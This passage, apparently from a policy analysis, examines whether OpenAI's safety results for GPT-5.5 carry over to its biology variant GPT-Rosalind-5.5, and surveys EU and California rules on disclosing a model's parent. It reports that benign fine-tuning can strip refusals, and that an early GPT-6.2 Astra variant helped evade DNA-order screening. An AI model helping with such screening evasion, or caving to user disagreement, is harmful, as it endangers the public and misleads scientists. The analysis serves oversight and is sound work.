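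OpenAI regards any single measurement of this kind as a lower bound, because users later find better prompts and software. More computing power can also raise scores. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more of it, beat GPT-5.5 by 5.5 points on the unpublished protocols, but OpenAI gives no result for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with similar computing power. A customer could approximate that setup by asking the model the same question many times and comparing the answers.

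OpenAI published no refusal rates for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which is the more serious omission. Readers can't tell how often the model refuses malicious requests, how often it refuses legitimate requests from scientists, or how either rate compares with GPT-5.5's. Refusals most need a before-and-after comparison because OpenAI changed them deliberately. The evidence that the model still refuses to help with weapons is OpenAI's description of how it trained the model.

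### The argument for carrying results over

OpenAI did not retest GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for AI self-improvement. It reasoned that the added biology data had nothing to do with the subject and that GPT-5.5 had not reached the High threshold. It also left out results for abilities outside biology, on the ground that these were comparable to GPT-5.5's and that the new model had the same model-level safety training. Spelled out in full, the argument for a carried-over evaluation looks something like this:

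Premise 1: The model that the developer tested is the parent of the specialised variant.

Premise 2: The added training data is unrelated to the risk in question.

Premise 3: The added training had no side effects on that risk.

Premise 4: The variant has the same safeguards as the parent, or better ones.

Conclusion: The parent's result holds for the variant.

This argument is quite good for AI self-improvement. The High threshold there is a model as useful to every OpenAI researcher as a very capable mid-career research engineer, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Let *s* be the parent's level of capability, Δ the largest increase that the extra training could plausibly cause, and *T* the threshold. The variant stays below High if

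*s* + Δ < *T*

OpenAI only has to show that the capability did not rise too far. If biology training had made the model worse at AI research, much as chemistry training made ether0 worse at conversation, the rating would still hold. Safeguards don't affect the comparison, because it concerns what the model can do without them.

There is also little reason to expect a large Δ. The biology data may have taught some skills that AI researchers also use, since GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has to write code and build statistical models for genomics. But its accuracy on long genomics analyses was barely higher than its parent's. The argument would fail mainly if GPT-5.5 had been just below the threshold, so OpenAI could strengthen it considerably by publishing the margin.

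Under OpenAI's policy, a model that it fine-tunes from one rated below High capability ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This rule doesn't apply to biology, where GPT-5.5 was already rated High, and OpenAI ran new tests in that area.

The argument is much weaker for general conduct, such as refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks and being honest with users. Even descent from the same model is weaker evidence here, because developers shape much of a model's conduct late in training. Two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 could have almost the same knowledge but refuse rather different requests, and OpenAI has not said which checkpoint it started from.

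Training a model on unrelated data can also weaken its refusals. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, training on booking-support messages, which have nothing to do with weapons or self-harm, removed most of the strong refusals. Qi and colleagues saw refusals weaken after training on ordinary helpful answers. A developer can argue that a model won't learn capabilities that are missing from its training data, but this argument doesn't apply to conduct, because almost any data might make the model lose behaviour it has already learned.

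The argument therefore depends on further training having no side effects, and experiments show that such effects are hard to predict. Li and colleagues found that two medical versions of the same Llama model differed greatly in how often they gave unsafe answers. OpenAI's safety training may well have prevented a similar loss of safety, but only a test could confirm that.

OpenAI also trained the model to stop refusing a class of difficult questions. This training might have changed only how the model responds to biology questions, or it might have made the model more willing to answer difficult technical questions in general. The published experiments on harmless fine-tuning don't establish which.

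OpenAI uses automated monitors that can block unsafe answers in real time on its widely distributed models, but it says that it does not use them for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, in biology or any other field. If the model failed to refuse a request for help with a cyberattack, OpenAI might find out later from its monitoring, but the user would already have the answer. Safety results for GPT-5.5 could therefore apply to GPT-Rosalind-5.5 only if GPT-5.5 was tested without the real-time monitors.

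OpenAI found that GPT-Rosalind's cybersecurity abilities were no greater than its parent model's, which is plausible because its extra training was on biology. But OpenAI did not publish the scores or name the tests, and it relied on GPT-Rosalind having inherited its parent's refusals.

### Why a developer would not repeat every test

A full set of safety tests takes a lot of computing and expert time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 70 pages before its section on severe hazards. They cover jailbreaks, health advice, hallucinations, deception and whether people can monitor the model's reasoning, and include evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The whole card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is ten pages long. Repeating every test for each variant would use resources that might do more good on a model with many more users.

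OpenAI now releases models so often that its policy calls for automated tests that can keep pace, with occasional, slower expert studies to check that the automated tests are still reliable. The company also expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next. If every new variant had to wait for a laboratory study, scientists would keep using an older model for months, and the delay might not make anyone safer.

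OpenAI can also point out that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 gained only a few points over GPT-5.5 on most tests, and that its few users belong to organisations the company vets.

This is a strong case for skipping the slowest and most expensive studies, but it doesn't justify skipping automated tests of refusals and honesty. OpenAI evidently finds some of these tests affordable for other variants, since its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the general model GPT-6.1 Terra, has sections on jailbreaks, hallucinations and deceptive behaviour towards users. Terra may well have a wider audience, which would justify more testing, but an automated test costs about the same to run however many customers a model has.

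A small change in a model's ability also does not reliably indicate how much its behaviour has changed. The clinical assistant in *SafeTune* came to refuse fewer requests, even though its exam score did not fall.

Vetting users reduces deliberate misuse but doesn't protect honest users from bad answers. A chemist at an approved company could still get a confident but wrong estimate of a drug's toxicity, or see the model change a correct answer as soon as the chemist disagrees. Since people may act on GPT-Rosalind's answers in the laboratory, testing its honesty could matter more than it does for the general model.

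### Access and Rosalind Biodefense

Before approving a customer, OpenAI considers whether it has a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, proper oversight of its research and the ability to control access. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening. Approved organisations must limit access to people who need it and take precautions against misuse by insiders. OpenAI monitors for misuse with methods including automated classifiers and account-level indicators, and specialists review some high-risk activity where possible. How much OpenAI can see depends on how the customer has deployed the model.

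The group of eligible users has grown quickly since the US-only launch in April 2026. In May, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it would sponsor access for trusted developers of tools such as epidemic models and early-detection systems. It also extended access to selected US government and allied organisations. In September, it opened the series to eligible organisations worldwide, and in October it began to sponsor academic laboratories.

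The biodefence partners include the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is working on medical countermeasures, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which wants to speed up vaccine development. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to build GPT-Rosalind into a platform for screening altered enzymes, partly to characterise emerging threats. OpenAI announced these first partnerships before it released GPT-Rosalind-5.5, while the April model was still current. It seems to have published no hazard scores for the April model.

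Broad refusals would cause the most trouble in biodefence, since people who assess threats have to ask about them. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) sets conditions for government use, including clearly bounded projects, authorised users and expert review of the model's scientific output. Approved uses exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, which broadly means experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. This is a sensible limit on customers, but OpenAI hasn't published a test of whether GPT-Rosalind recognises and declines such work, so enforcement may depend largely on the customers and on later monitoring.

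Vetting also has to work more often as the number of customers grows. Suppose, as an invented example, that each approved organisation independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of containing someone who seriously misused the model. The chance of at least one such case in a year would be about 5% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 1,000. A safeguards plan that was adequate for a small research preview therefore needs to be reviewed after each expansion. OpenAI's stricter monitoring of the Discovery tier may be a response to this problem.

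### A loss of refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra

Some of the best recent evidence on how easily refusals can change within a model family comes from a general model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent assessment of OpenAI's flagship model before its November release. SecureBio tested some variants with the finished product's full safeguards, one with its biology classifiers switched off, and one with no biological safeguards.

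One benchmark tests whether a model will help someone evade the safety screening of DNA orders. With the classifiers off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release checkpoints, such as GPT-6 Astra's, had refused all of them. In some cases the variant replaced the hazardous sequence with a harmless one and continued to help. That reduces the direct risk, but SecureBio warns that the same help could be useful with a harmful sequence.

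SecureBio reported its preliminary findings to OpenAI on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The updated variant refused every request, even with the classifiers off. In the variants with full production safeguards, the classifiers had blocked the requests throughout. SecureBio's account therefore gives no sign that the weakness reached the public.

The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra differed greatly from GPT-6 Astra in its refusals, but the model's knowledge of virology changed little. On SecureBio's virology test, four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between about 59% and 62%, only slightly above GPT-6 Astra and far above the expert baseline of 21.6%.

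GPT-6.2 Astra is not a life sciences model, and SecureBio does not attribute the missing refusals to biology training. The finding concerns one early variant and one benchmark, so it is not evidence that GPT-Rosalind's refusals are weak. It does show that a company's next model may not refuse even when its earlier models had a perfect record. An outside tester reported the problem, though OpenAI might have noticed it by itself.

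Failed refusals could have worse consequences in a specialised variant. GPT-6.2 Astra had classifiers as a second line of defence, though SecureBio notes that a jailbreak could bypass such classifiers or a developer could disable them for trusted access. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has no real-time blocking. If its refusals had failed in the same way, an approved user would have received the answers.

### What OpenAI tested in GPT-Rosalind-6

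For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI kept four of the June hazard tests: two on laboratory protocols, one on threat-related knowledge and one on virology. It dropped the protein-binding and DNA-design tests and added four others. These cover how virus shells of a kind used in gene therapy assemble, how the protein SHP2 functions, how coronaviruses enter cells, and how plasmids (small loops of DNA found in bacteria) evolve together with the viruses that infect bacteria.

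The new tests match the hazard better, since three of the four involve viruses. OpenAI may also have wanted tests that separate strong models, which the protein test did poorly when every score was close to zero. The disadvantage is that readers can't tell whether GPT-Rosalind-6 improved at the design tasks on which its predecessor scored low, although they can still compare the June and October models on troubleshooting and knowledge.

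The October addendum has separate sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, whereas in June OpenAI covered each in one sentence of the introduction. A separate section could contain new test results, or a fuller explanation of why OpenAI relied on the parent model's results. The difference could be very important for cybersecurity, because in September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold in that area. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

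If GPT-Rosalind-6 descends from Astra, it may have inherited much of Astra's cyber ability. A finding that its cyber skills were "at or below" its parent's would then be far less reassuring than it was in June. If its parent is another GPT-6 model, the risk could be lower. Readers therefore need to know which model is the parent to interpret a carried-over cyber result.

OpenAI seems to have handled general conduct much as it did in June. The addendum goes directly from beneficial abilities to hazard tests, with no sections in between on jailbreaks, hallucinations or deception.

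The ratings may not be comparable either. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after Astra had approached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If new definitions were in force by the end of October, a High rating for GPT-Rosalind-6 might not mean the same as one for GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

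### Outside scrutiny

No outside organisation seems to have published a safety evaluation of any GPT-Rosalind model. SecureBio and Gryphon Scientific contributed questions to the June tests, but OpenAI reported the results itself. OpenAI's policy provides for outside testing when the company judges that a release warrants it, and lists models above the High threshold as particular candidates for independent tests of safeguards. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is above that threshold, and it differs from the usual models more in its safeguards than in its abilities.

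Outside groups have examined OpenAI's general models more closely than GPT-Rosalind, even in biology. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test by Sequitur Research of how much simulated laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could do alone. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes, in a project that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would cause concern.

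OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new biological threats from a version without safeguards. They used simple, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might, and concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. This test addressed the danger of new threats more directly than any of the June tests of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, but its prompts imitated a beginner, while the Critical threshold concerns help for experts.

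The verdict doesn't apply to GPT-Rosalind-6. OpenAI published that model's addendum more than two weeks before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and has not said that either model was built from the other. A model with extra training in biology might also be better at the task the experts found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at.

An independent test of GPT-Rosalind's refusals would be more useful than another measurement of its knowledge. SecureBio already has a benchmark that includes hazardous biology questions, which a model should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer. With OpenAI's permission, it could run the benchmark on GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-5.5, with and without GPT-5.5's filters. The comparison would show how much OpenAI had loosened the refusals and whether GPT-Rosalind-5.5 still refused the most hazardous requests.

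## What developers are required to disclose about lineage, and what more they may owe

As of December 2026, the European Union and California both have laws in force requiring developers to publish information about advanced AI models. Only the EU rules require developers to name a parent model, and they probably don't require it when a company builds a specialised variant from its own general model, as OpenAI did with GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

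| Rule | Does it ask for the parent's name? | Who sees the answer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary of training content | Yes, if the model is a modified version of another one | Everyone | In force |
| EU technical documentation | Not explicitly | Authorities, on request | In force |
| Documentation form in the EU Code of Practice | Yes | Authorities on request, and companies that build on the model | Voluntary |
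| Safety report under the EU Code of Practice | It asks how versions of a model differ | The EU's AI Office | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | No | Everyone | In force |

### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act regulates what it calls general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts if it can generate language, or make images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total is a standard measure of the computing used to train a model. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks doesn't count, however much computing it took. The Commission's examples include models that only transcribe speech or play chess.

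GPT-Rosalind-5.5 almost certainly counts, because it keeps most of GPT-5.5's general abilities. FutureHouse's ether0 is harder to classify. It descends from a general model, but it can no longer hold a conversation and works mainly on molecules, so FutureHouse could argue that it is too narrow to count.

The DNA model Evo 2 probably falls outside the rules, despite its size, because it generates DNA rather than language. It would count only if the Commission considered it exceptionally general. The guidelines estimate the training operations of a standard language model as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Evo 2 has a different design, but the formula gives a rough figure of 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁴, which is some twenty times the threshold.

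Article 2(6) of the Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and the developer of a life sciences model might try to rely on this. The argument looks weak for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, since the Commission would probably regard it as a version of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sells for all kinds of work. It would be stronger for a model that a university trained from scratch for its own laboratories.

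The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It has therefore been relevant to GPT-Rosalind since at least September 2026, when OpenAI opened the series to organisations outside the United States.

### What the EU requires, and who sees it

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the main duties as of July 2026. Under the EU AI Act, the provider (the company that puts a general-purpose model on the market) must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give other documentation to companies that want to build the model into their products. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

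The public summary is the most useful of these for tracing lineage. Providers have to follow the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025). In the "Model dependencies" field, a provider whose model is a modified version of a general-purpose model already on the EU market must name that model and its version, and link to its summary if there is one. Elsewhere in the template, the provider names any general-purpose model on the market that generated synthetic training data, and gives information about unreleased models used this way.

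If ether0 needed a summary, FutureHouse would have to name its parent model, from Mistral, and its teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, and describe the specialist models that generated most of the later training examples. It probably wouldn't have to mention Gemini 1.5 Pro, which filtered out incoherent examples, because the summary template excludes models that only clean or enrich data.

The template requires less detail about the data a developer adds. The provider gives the amount of text as less than 1 billion tokens, between 1 billion and 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It has to name a public dataset only if the dataset's size exceeds 3% of the combined size of all public datasets of the same kind used in training. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the cut-off would be 300 billion tokens. The 14 million biomedical abstracts used to train PubMedBERT would come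 to about 4 billion tokens, at roughly 300 tokens each. A developer could add all of them to a large general model's training data and describe them only in general terms.

The technical documentation for authorities is more detailed, but the EU AI Act's *Annex XI*, which lists what it must contain, has no item for a parent model. The annex requires the training methods, main design choices, data provenance and amount of computing. These would be hard to describe honestly for a further-trained model without mentioning the model it started from. For the most powerful models, the annex also requires evaluation results and, where applicable, details of fine-tuning.

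The *Model Documentation Form* fills this gap for developers who follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. On it, they give the name and version of any parent model already on the market. Developers should share this information with companies that build on the model without waiting to be asked, but authorities must request it and state their reasons. A drug company that only queries GPT-Rosalind may not count as building on it, while an organisation that integrates the model into a screening platform has a stronger case.

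Developers who release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both kinds of documentation, unless the model is one of the most powerful. They still have to publish the training summary. The developer of an openly released biology model could therefore have to name its parent model publicly, even without having to provide the authorities with a technical file.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the EU market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025) explains.

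### Variants made by another company

Many companies fine-tune models that others built, and the Commission doesn't want all of them to take on a provider's duties. Under its guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risks. The practical test is whether the modification used more than one-third as much computing as went into the original model.

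Suppose the parent took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. One-third of that is 10²⁵, so a company that used 9 × 10²⁴ operations to turn it into a biology model would not have a provider's duties, but one that used 1.1 × 10²⁵ would. The parent's training also exceeded 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. The second company would have to notify the Commission, assess those risks and reduce them.

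Very few companies would reach this threshold. Under the guidelines' formula, training a standard model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations. To become the model's provider, another company would have to train it on about 3.3 trillion more tokens, roughly 800 times the number in the abstracts used to train PubMedBERT. That additional training would take 10²⁵ operations, or around 5.6 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s working at half their maximum speed. FutureHouse's last round of reinforcement learning for ether0 took about 37,000 chip-hours.

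The threshold falls if the second company doesn't know how much computing was used to train the parent and can't estimate it. If the parent poses systemic risk, the threshold becomes one-third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If the company uses 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train its biology model, it therefore counts as a provider if it lacks the parent's figure, but not if it has it. Companies could often lack the figure, because under the Code's documentation form it goes to authorities but not to the companies that build on a model.

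For less powerful parents, the fallback threshold is about 3.3 × 10²² operations. Owkin used far less than even that to make the larger OwkinZero from Qwen3. The 140 chip-hours it used would come to about 5 × 10²⁰ operations if the chips were H100s running at full speed. Owkin named Qwen3 in its paper, though the EU rules would not have required it to.

Cursor's coding model Composer 2 is a rare example above the threshold, since an employee's figures suggest that Cursor used around three times as much computing on it as went into its parent, Kimi K2.5. If Cursor offered Composer 2 in the EU, and Kimi K2.5 was already on the market there, Cursor would have had to name Kimi in a public summary. The Commission could not yet impose fines when Cursor launched the model without naming Kimi.

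The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its safety changes. Qi and colleagues greatly weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it for a single pass through a harmless dataset, which would use a tiny fraction of the threshold. In principle, such a change could still make a company a provider, because the guidelines describe the one-third figure as indicative and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible, stating that companies become providers "specifically when" they pass one-third. A company that has fine-tuned a model with little computing will probably rely on that sentence.

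The rule also leaves gaps in the public record. Each summary links to the parent model's, so in theory a reader could follow the links back to the original model. But a company below the one-third threshold doesn't have to publish a summary. If several companies modify a model in turn and each stays below the threshold, most of the links in a long lineage could be missing.

The Commission defends the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". A duty on every fine-tuned model would indeed be wasteful, because most models on Hugging Face have hardly any users. A threshold based on a product's sales or hazards would also spare those developers, and would be more likely to cover a commercial biology model.

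### Variants a developer makes from its own model

The one-third test doesn't apply when OpenAI modifies its own models. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pretraining run and to include everything the same provider does to it afterwards. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, a provider's own fine-tuning for specialisation therefore produces "never a new model".

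On this reading, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 are versions of one model. OpenAI probably doesn't have to enter GPT-5.5 as a parent in the public summary, because it has not modified a different model. The template's wording leaves some doubt, since GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was made by fine-tuning a model already on the market. OpenAI might also be able to use one summary for both versions if the answers would be identical. The categories are so broad that a modest amount of added biology data might not change many answers.

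A company that trains heavily on another company's model has to name that model publicly, but it may not have to name a model of its own, even though it knows exactly which checkpoint it used. The one phrase in OpenAI's system card could therefore reveal more about GPT-Rosalind-5.5's parent than the summary that EU law requires.

The Commission sensibly treats a model and its variants as one because developers constantly distil, compress and merge their models, which makes it hard to say where one ends and the next begins. Under this rule, the provider's duties continue for as long as the model is in use, and a developer can't escape them by renaming a variant. OpenAI would have to keep its documentation up to date and keep assessing the risks after adding biology training. However, most of that work is for the authorities, and customers don't see it.

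The rule could also affect deadlines. If a developer makes a biology model in 2026 from a general model that it put on the EU market before August 2025, the biology model may share the older model's extra time to comply. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is unlikely to qualify, because GPT-5.5 dates from 2026, but it could if OpenAI built GPT-5.5 on an earlier model's pretraining run.

All of this depends on the Commission's interpretation of the Act in its guidelines, which are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

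### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to a rule on when a developer may carry safety results over from one model to another. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is meant for the small group of companies whose models pose systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for these companies to show that they comply with the AI Act.

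A developer that follows the Code may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for one risk at a time. The reference model must have been through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The developer also needs to know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for a developer's own models. The comparison then has three conditions:

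1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick, up-to-date benchmarks. The developer may ignore small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference in abilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards is likely to raise the risk materially.

The Code lists four risks that every developer must consider. The table applies the conditions to GPT-Rosalind-5.5, with GPT-5.5 as the reference model, using the evidence OpenAI published in June.

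| Risk | Evidence on GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Similarly safe or safer? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Higher scores on some hazard tests, and fewer refusals | Probably not |
| Cyberattacks | Skills at or below GPT-5.5's, but no real-time blocking | Possibly |
| Loss of human control | No new results for AI self-improvement, on the ground that the added data was unrelated | Not without a new test |
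| Harmful manipulation | No separate results | Not without a new test |

Biology is the clearest case. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 clearly outperformed its parent on unpublished laboratory protocols, and OpenAI deliberately changed its refusals. OpenAI could argue that it compensates by vetting customers, which is a real safeguard and one of the Code's examples, but vetting doesn't change the model's scores. OpenAI would have to show that the increase in skill was too small to matter.

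The Code seems stricter than OpenAI's published reasoning on loss of control, because it would also call for benchmark scores for the new model, even if only from a quick automated test. OpenAI may have run such tests without publishing the results.

A developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators for a risk on which its model counts as "similarly safe or safer". It can also skip the public summary of its safety report if the model qualifies. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 probably doesn't qualify for biological risk, so the Code would normally call for outside evaluation of that risk unless OpenAI had looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. No such evaluation seems to be public, but a confidential one could exist, or OpenAI might argue that tests of GPT-5.5 cover all its versions.

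Siméon Campos, speaking about *The EU Code of Practice*, called this "a pretty broad ranging clause". His example was a developer that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, demonstrates that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet. The clause works well there because Opus is the most capable of the three, so testing it covers the worst case. But a specialised variant can be weaker than its parent in most subjects and stronger in the one that makes it hazardous, so the developer has to compare the two models separately for each risk.

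### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The report must appear before or at the same time as the model (Mayer Brown, 2025).

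The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The parent in the example above, at 3 × 10²⁵, meets the threshold for the EU's strictest duties but is not a frontier model in California. Its developer would have to use more than 7 × 10²⁵ further operations on a variant before SB 53 applied. OpenAI has not said how much computing it used to train GPT-5.5.

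The Act does not seem to define "substantially modified", and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 could be classified either way. OpenAI described the model's training as incremental, and most of its gains over GPT-5.5 were a few percentage points. But OpenAI also changed which biology questions the model refuses and removed real-time blocking, and both changes matter for the risks that the Act addresses. A regulator interested in safety should give more weight to these two changes.

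Another California law, AB 2013, offers a possible guide. According to CalMatters, it requires developers to post documentation about their training data before they make a generative AI system, or a "substantial modification" of one, publicly available to Californians. The law defines "substantial modification" to include fine-tuning that materially changes how a system functions or performs. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would probably meet this definition, but a court need not apply it to SB 53. It is also unclear whether a model that only vetted organisations can use is "publicly available".

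OpenAI published the system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on the day it announced the model, so it met SB 53's deadline if the law applied. It may not have met the deadline for the first GPT-Rosalind, for which it seems not to have published a card. If the parent model, perhaps GPT-5.4, was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and OpenAI modified it substantially, a transparency report was due by 16 April 2026. Even then, OpenAI would have breached the law only if it had not published the required information elsewhere.

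Under the Act, a developer can publish a complete transparency report for a life sciences model without naming a parent model or revealing whether it trained the model from scratch. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers, which ZwillGen describes as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

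The Act's definition of a catastrophe covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar for severe harm. A developer that tests a variant only against its own thresholds could therefore miss harms that the Act counts as catastrophic.

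SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the report, whereas an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits. Anthropic supported SB 53 and called it a "trust-but-verify" approach, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. But the law provides little to verify about lineage, because it doesn't require developers to disclose the parent model or the added data.

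New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Amendments agreed at the time brought it closer to SB 53 and set it to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it places no duties on developers yet. A federal statute could override both states' laws, but Congress does not appear to have passed one. In December 2025, President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order does not repeal them.

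### What customers need beyond the legal minimum

A developer could follow all these rules and still leave a laboratory unable to judge whether the parent's safety results apply to the variant. To judge this, the laboratory needs the parent's name, the exact checkpoint, a description of the added data, an account of how the variant's refusals differ from the parent's, and a list of the tests that the developer ran only on the parent. Some of these are much easier to disclose than others.

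The case for naming the parent model is very strong. Naming it takes little effort and helps customers find the right safety report. A company may have commercial reasons to hide that its "purpose-built" model started from a competitor's, but its customers have an interest in knowing, and the parent may become known anyway, as Cursor found with Composer 2.

The security argument against naming a parent model is that descendants can inherit its weakness to jailbreaks, so an attacker who knows the parent can practise on it. This is a weak reason for OpenAI to withhold the name, since anyone would guess that an OpenAI biology model descends from a recent OpenAI general model. It is a better reason for a small company that has built a closed product on an open model, but the company would still do better to test the known jailbreaks on its own model than to hope that nobody identifies the parent.

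Developers can identify the exact checkpoint without disclosing much that is sensitive. On the Code's documentation form, they are already asked to give the authorities evidence of a model's identity, such as a secure hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it reveals practically nothing about the file's contents. A developer could publish the hash of the checkpoint it built the variant from and the hash of the one it used for each safety test. If the two matched, customers would know that the developer had tested the variant's actual parent. If they differed, the developer could explain what had changed. Outsiders couldn't check a closed model's hash, but an auditor with access to the weights could.

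Developers have the best case for secrecy about the data they added. A drug company may have supplied unpublished results on condition that they stay private, and a detailed description of the data would help competitors. A list of hazardous material in the training data could also help someone who wanted to build a dangerous model. But a developer could publish a useful summary without those details, stating roughly how many tokens it added, what share came from each broad field, whether the material included virology, and which models wrote any of it. FutureHouse published far more than this about ether0, although as a research organisation it had less to lose than a company that sells access to its model.

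Changes in refusals deserve the most attention in a life sciences model, because developers often make them on purpose. A developer could responsibly publish how often the parent and the variant refuse hazardous requests, though not a list of the dangerous questions that the variant will answer. If a developer reported that the parent refused 95% of the hazardous requests in a private test and the variant refused 90%, customers would learn that the safeguards had weakened, while an attacker would learn little. The same test could include harmless questions to show scientists how often each model refuses legitimate work. OpenAI published no such rates for GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

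A list of carried-over tests is the easiest disclosure to justify in terms of effort, because the developer has already decided which tests to skip and only has to write down the decision and the reason. Samwald and colleagues accept that developers need not repeat assessments that still fit the model, and OpenAI explained why it relied on GPT-5.5's result for AI self-improvement. A fuller list would separate results that OpenAI reused for a stated reason from tests it didn't mention.

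Cost becomes a serious objection if disclosure leads to demands for new tests. A company might disclose less if it were criticised every time it admitted reusing a result. Regulators could reduce this incentive by openly accepting carried-over results when the reasoning for reusing them is good, as the Code does to some extent. They could also ask less of small developers. A university group that fine-tunes a model for 20 researchers can reasonably disclose only the parent model and the dataset.

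Public attention mostly goes to general models, so it doesn't make up for the gaps in the law. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that compares developers' safety reports, had 28 entries by September 2026. Nine were for OpenAI models, but none was for GPT-Rosalind. A specialised model with few users may get little outside scrutiny even when its developer publishes a card.

### Telling regulators in confidence

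A developer can also give sensitive details to a regulator or an independent evaluator without publishing them. Under the EU's documentation form, for example, the AI Office can get a model's training computation to two significant figures and national authorities can get the order of magnitude, but companies that build on the model get neither. The law requires the authorities to protect any trade secrets they receive.

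The Code goes further for models that pose systemic risk. Developers who follow it give the AI Office a safety report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The report describes how the versions of a model differ in their risks and safeguards, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A developer that deliberately makes a material change to a model, such as through further post-training, has to finish a new assessment before offering the changed version in the EU. The AI Office might therefore have a detailed comparison of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-5.5, but neither the Office nor OpenAI has published one.

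Samwald and colleagues also want developers to publish a shortened version of the report, with commercially sensitive details removed, when needed to assess or reduce risks. This is a reasonable compromise for data and test questions, but it works less well for the parent model's name and the refusal rates, which are most useful to the people who choose and use the model. If these appear only in the full report filed in Brussels, a scientist whose assistant gives a wrong toxicity estimate can't consult them.

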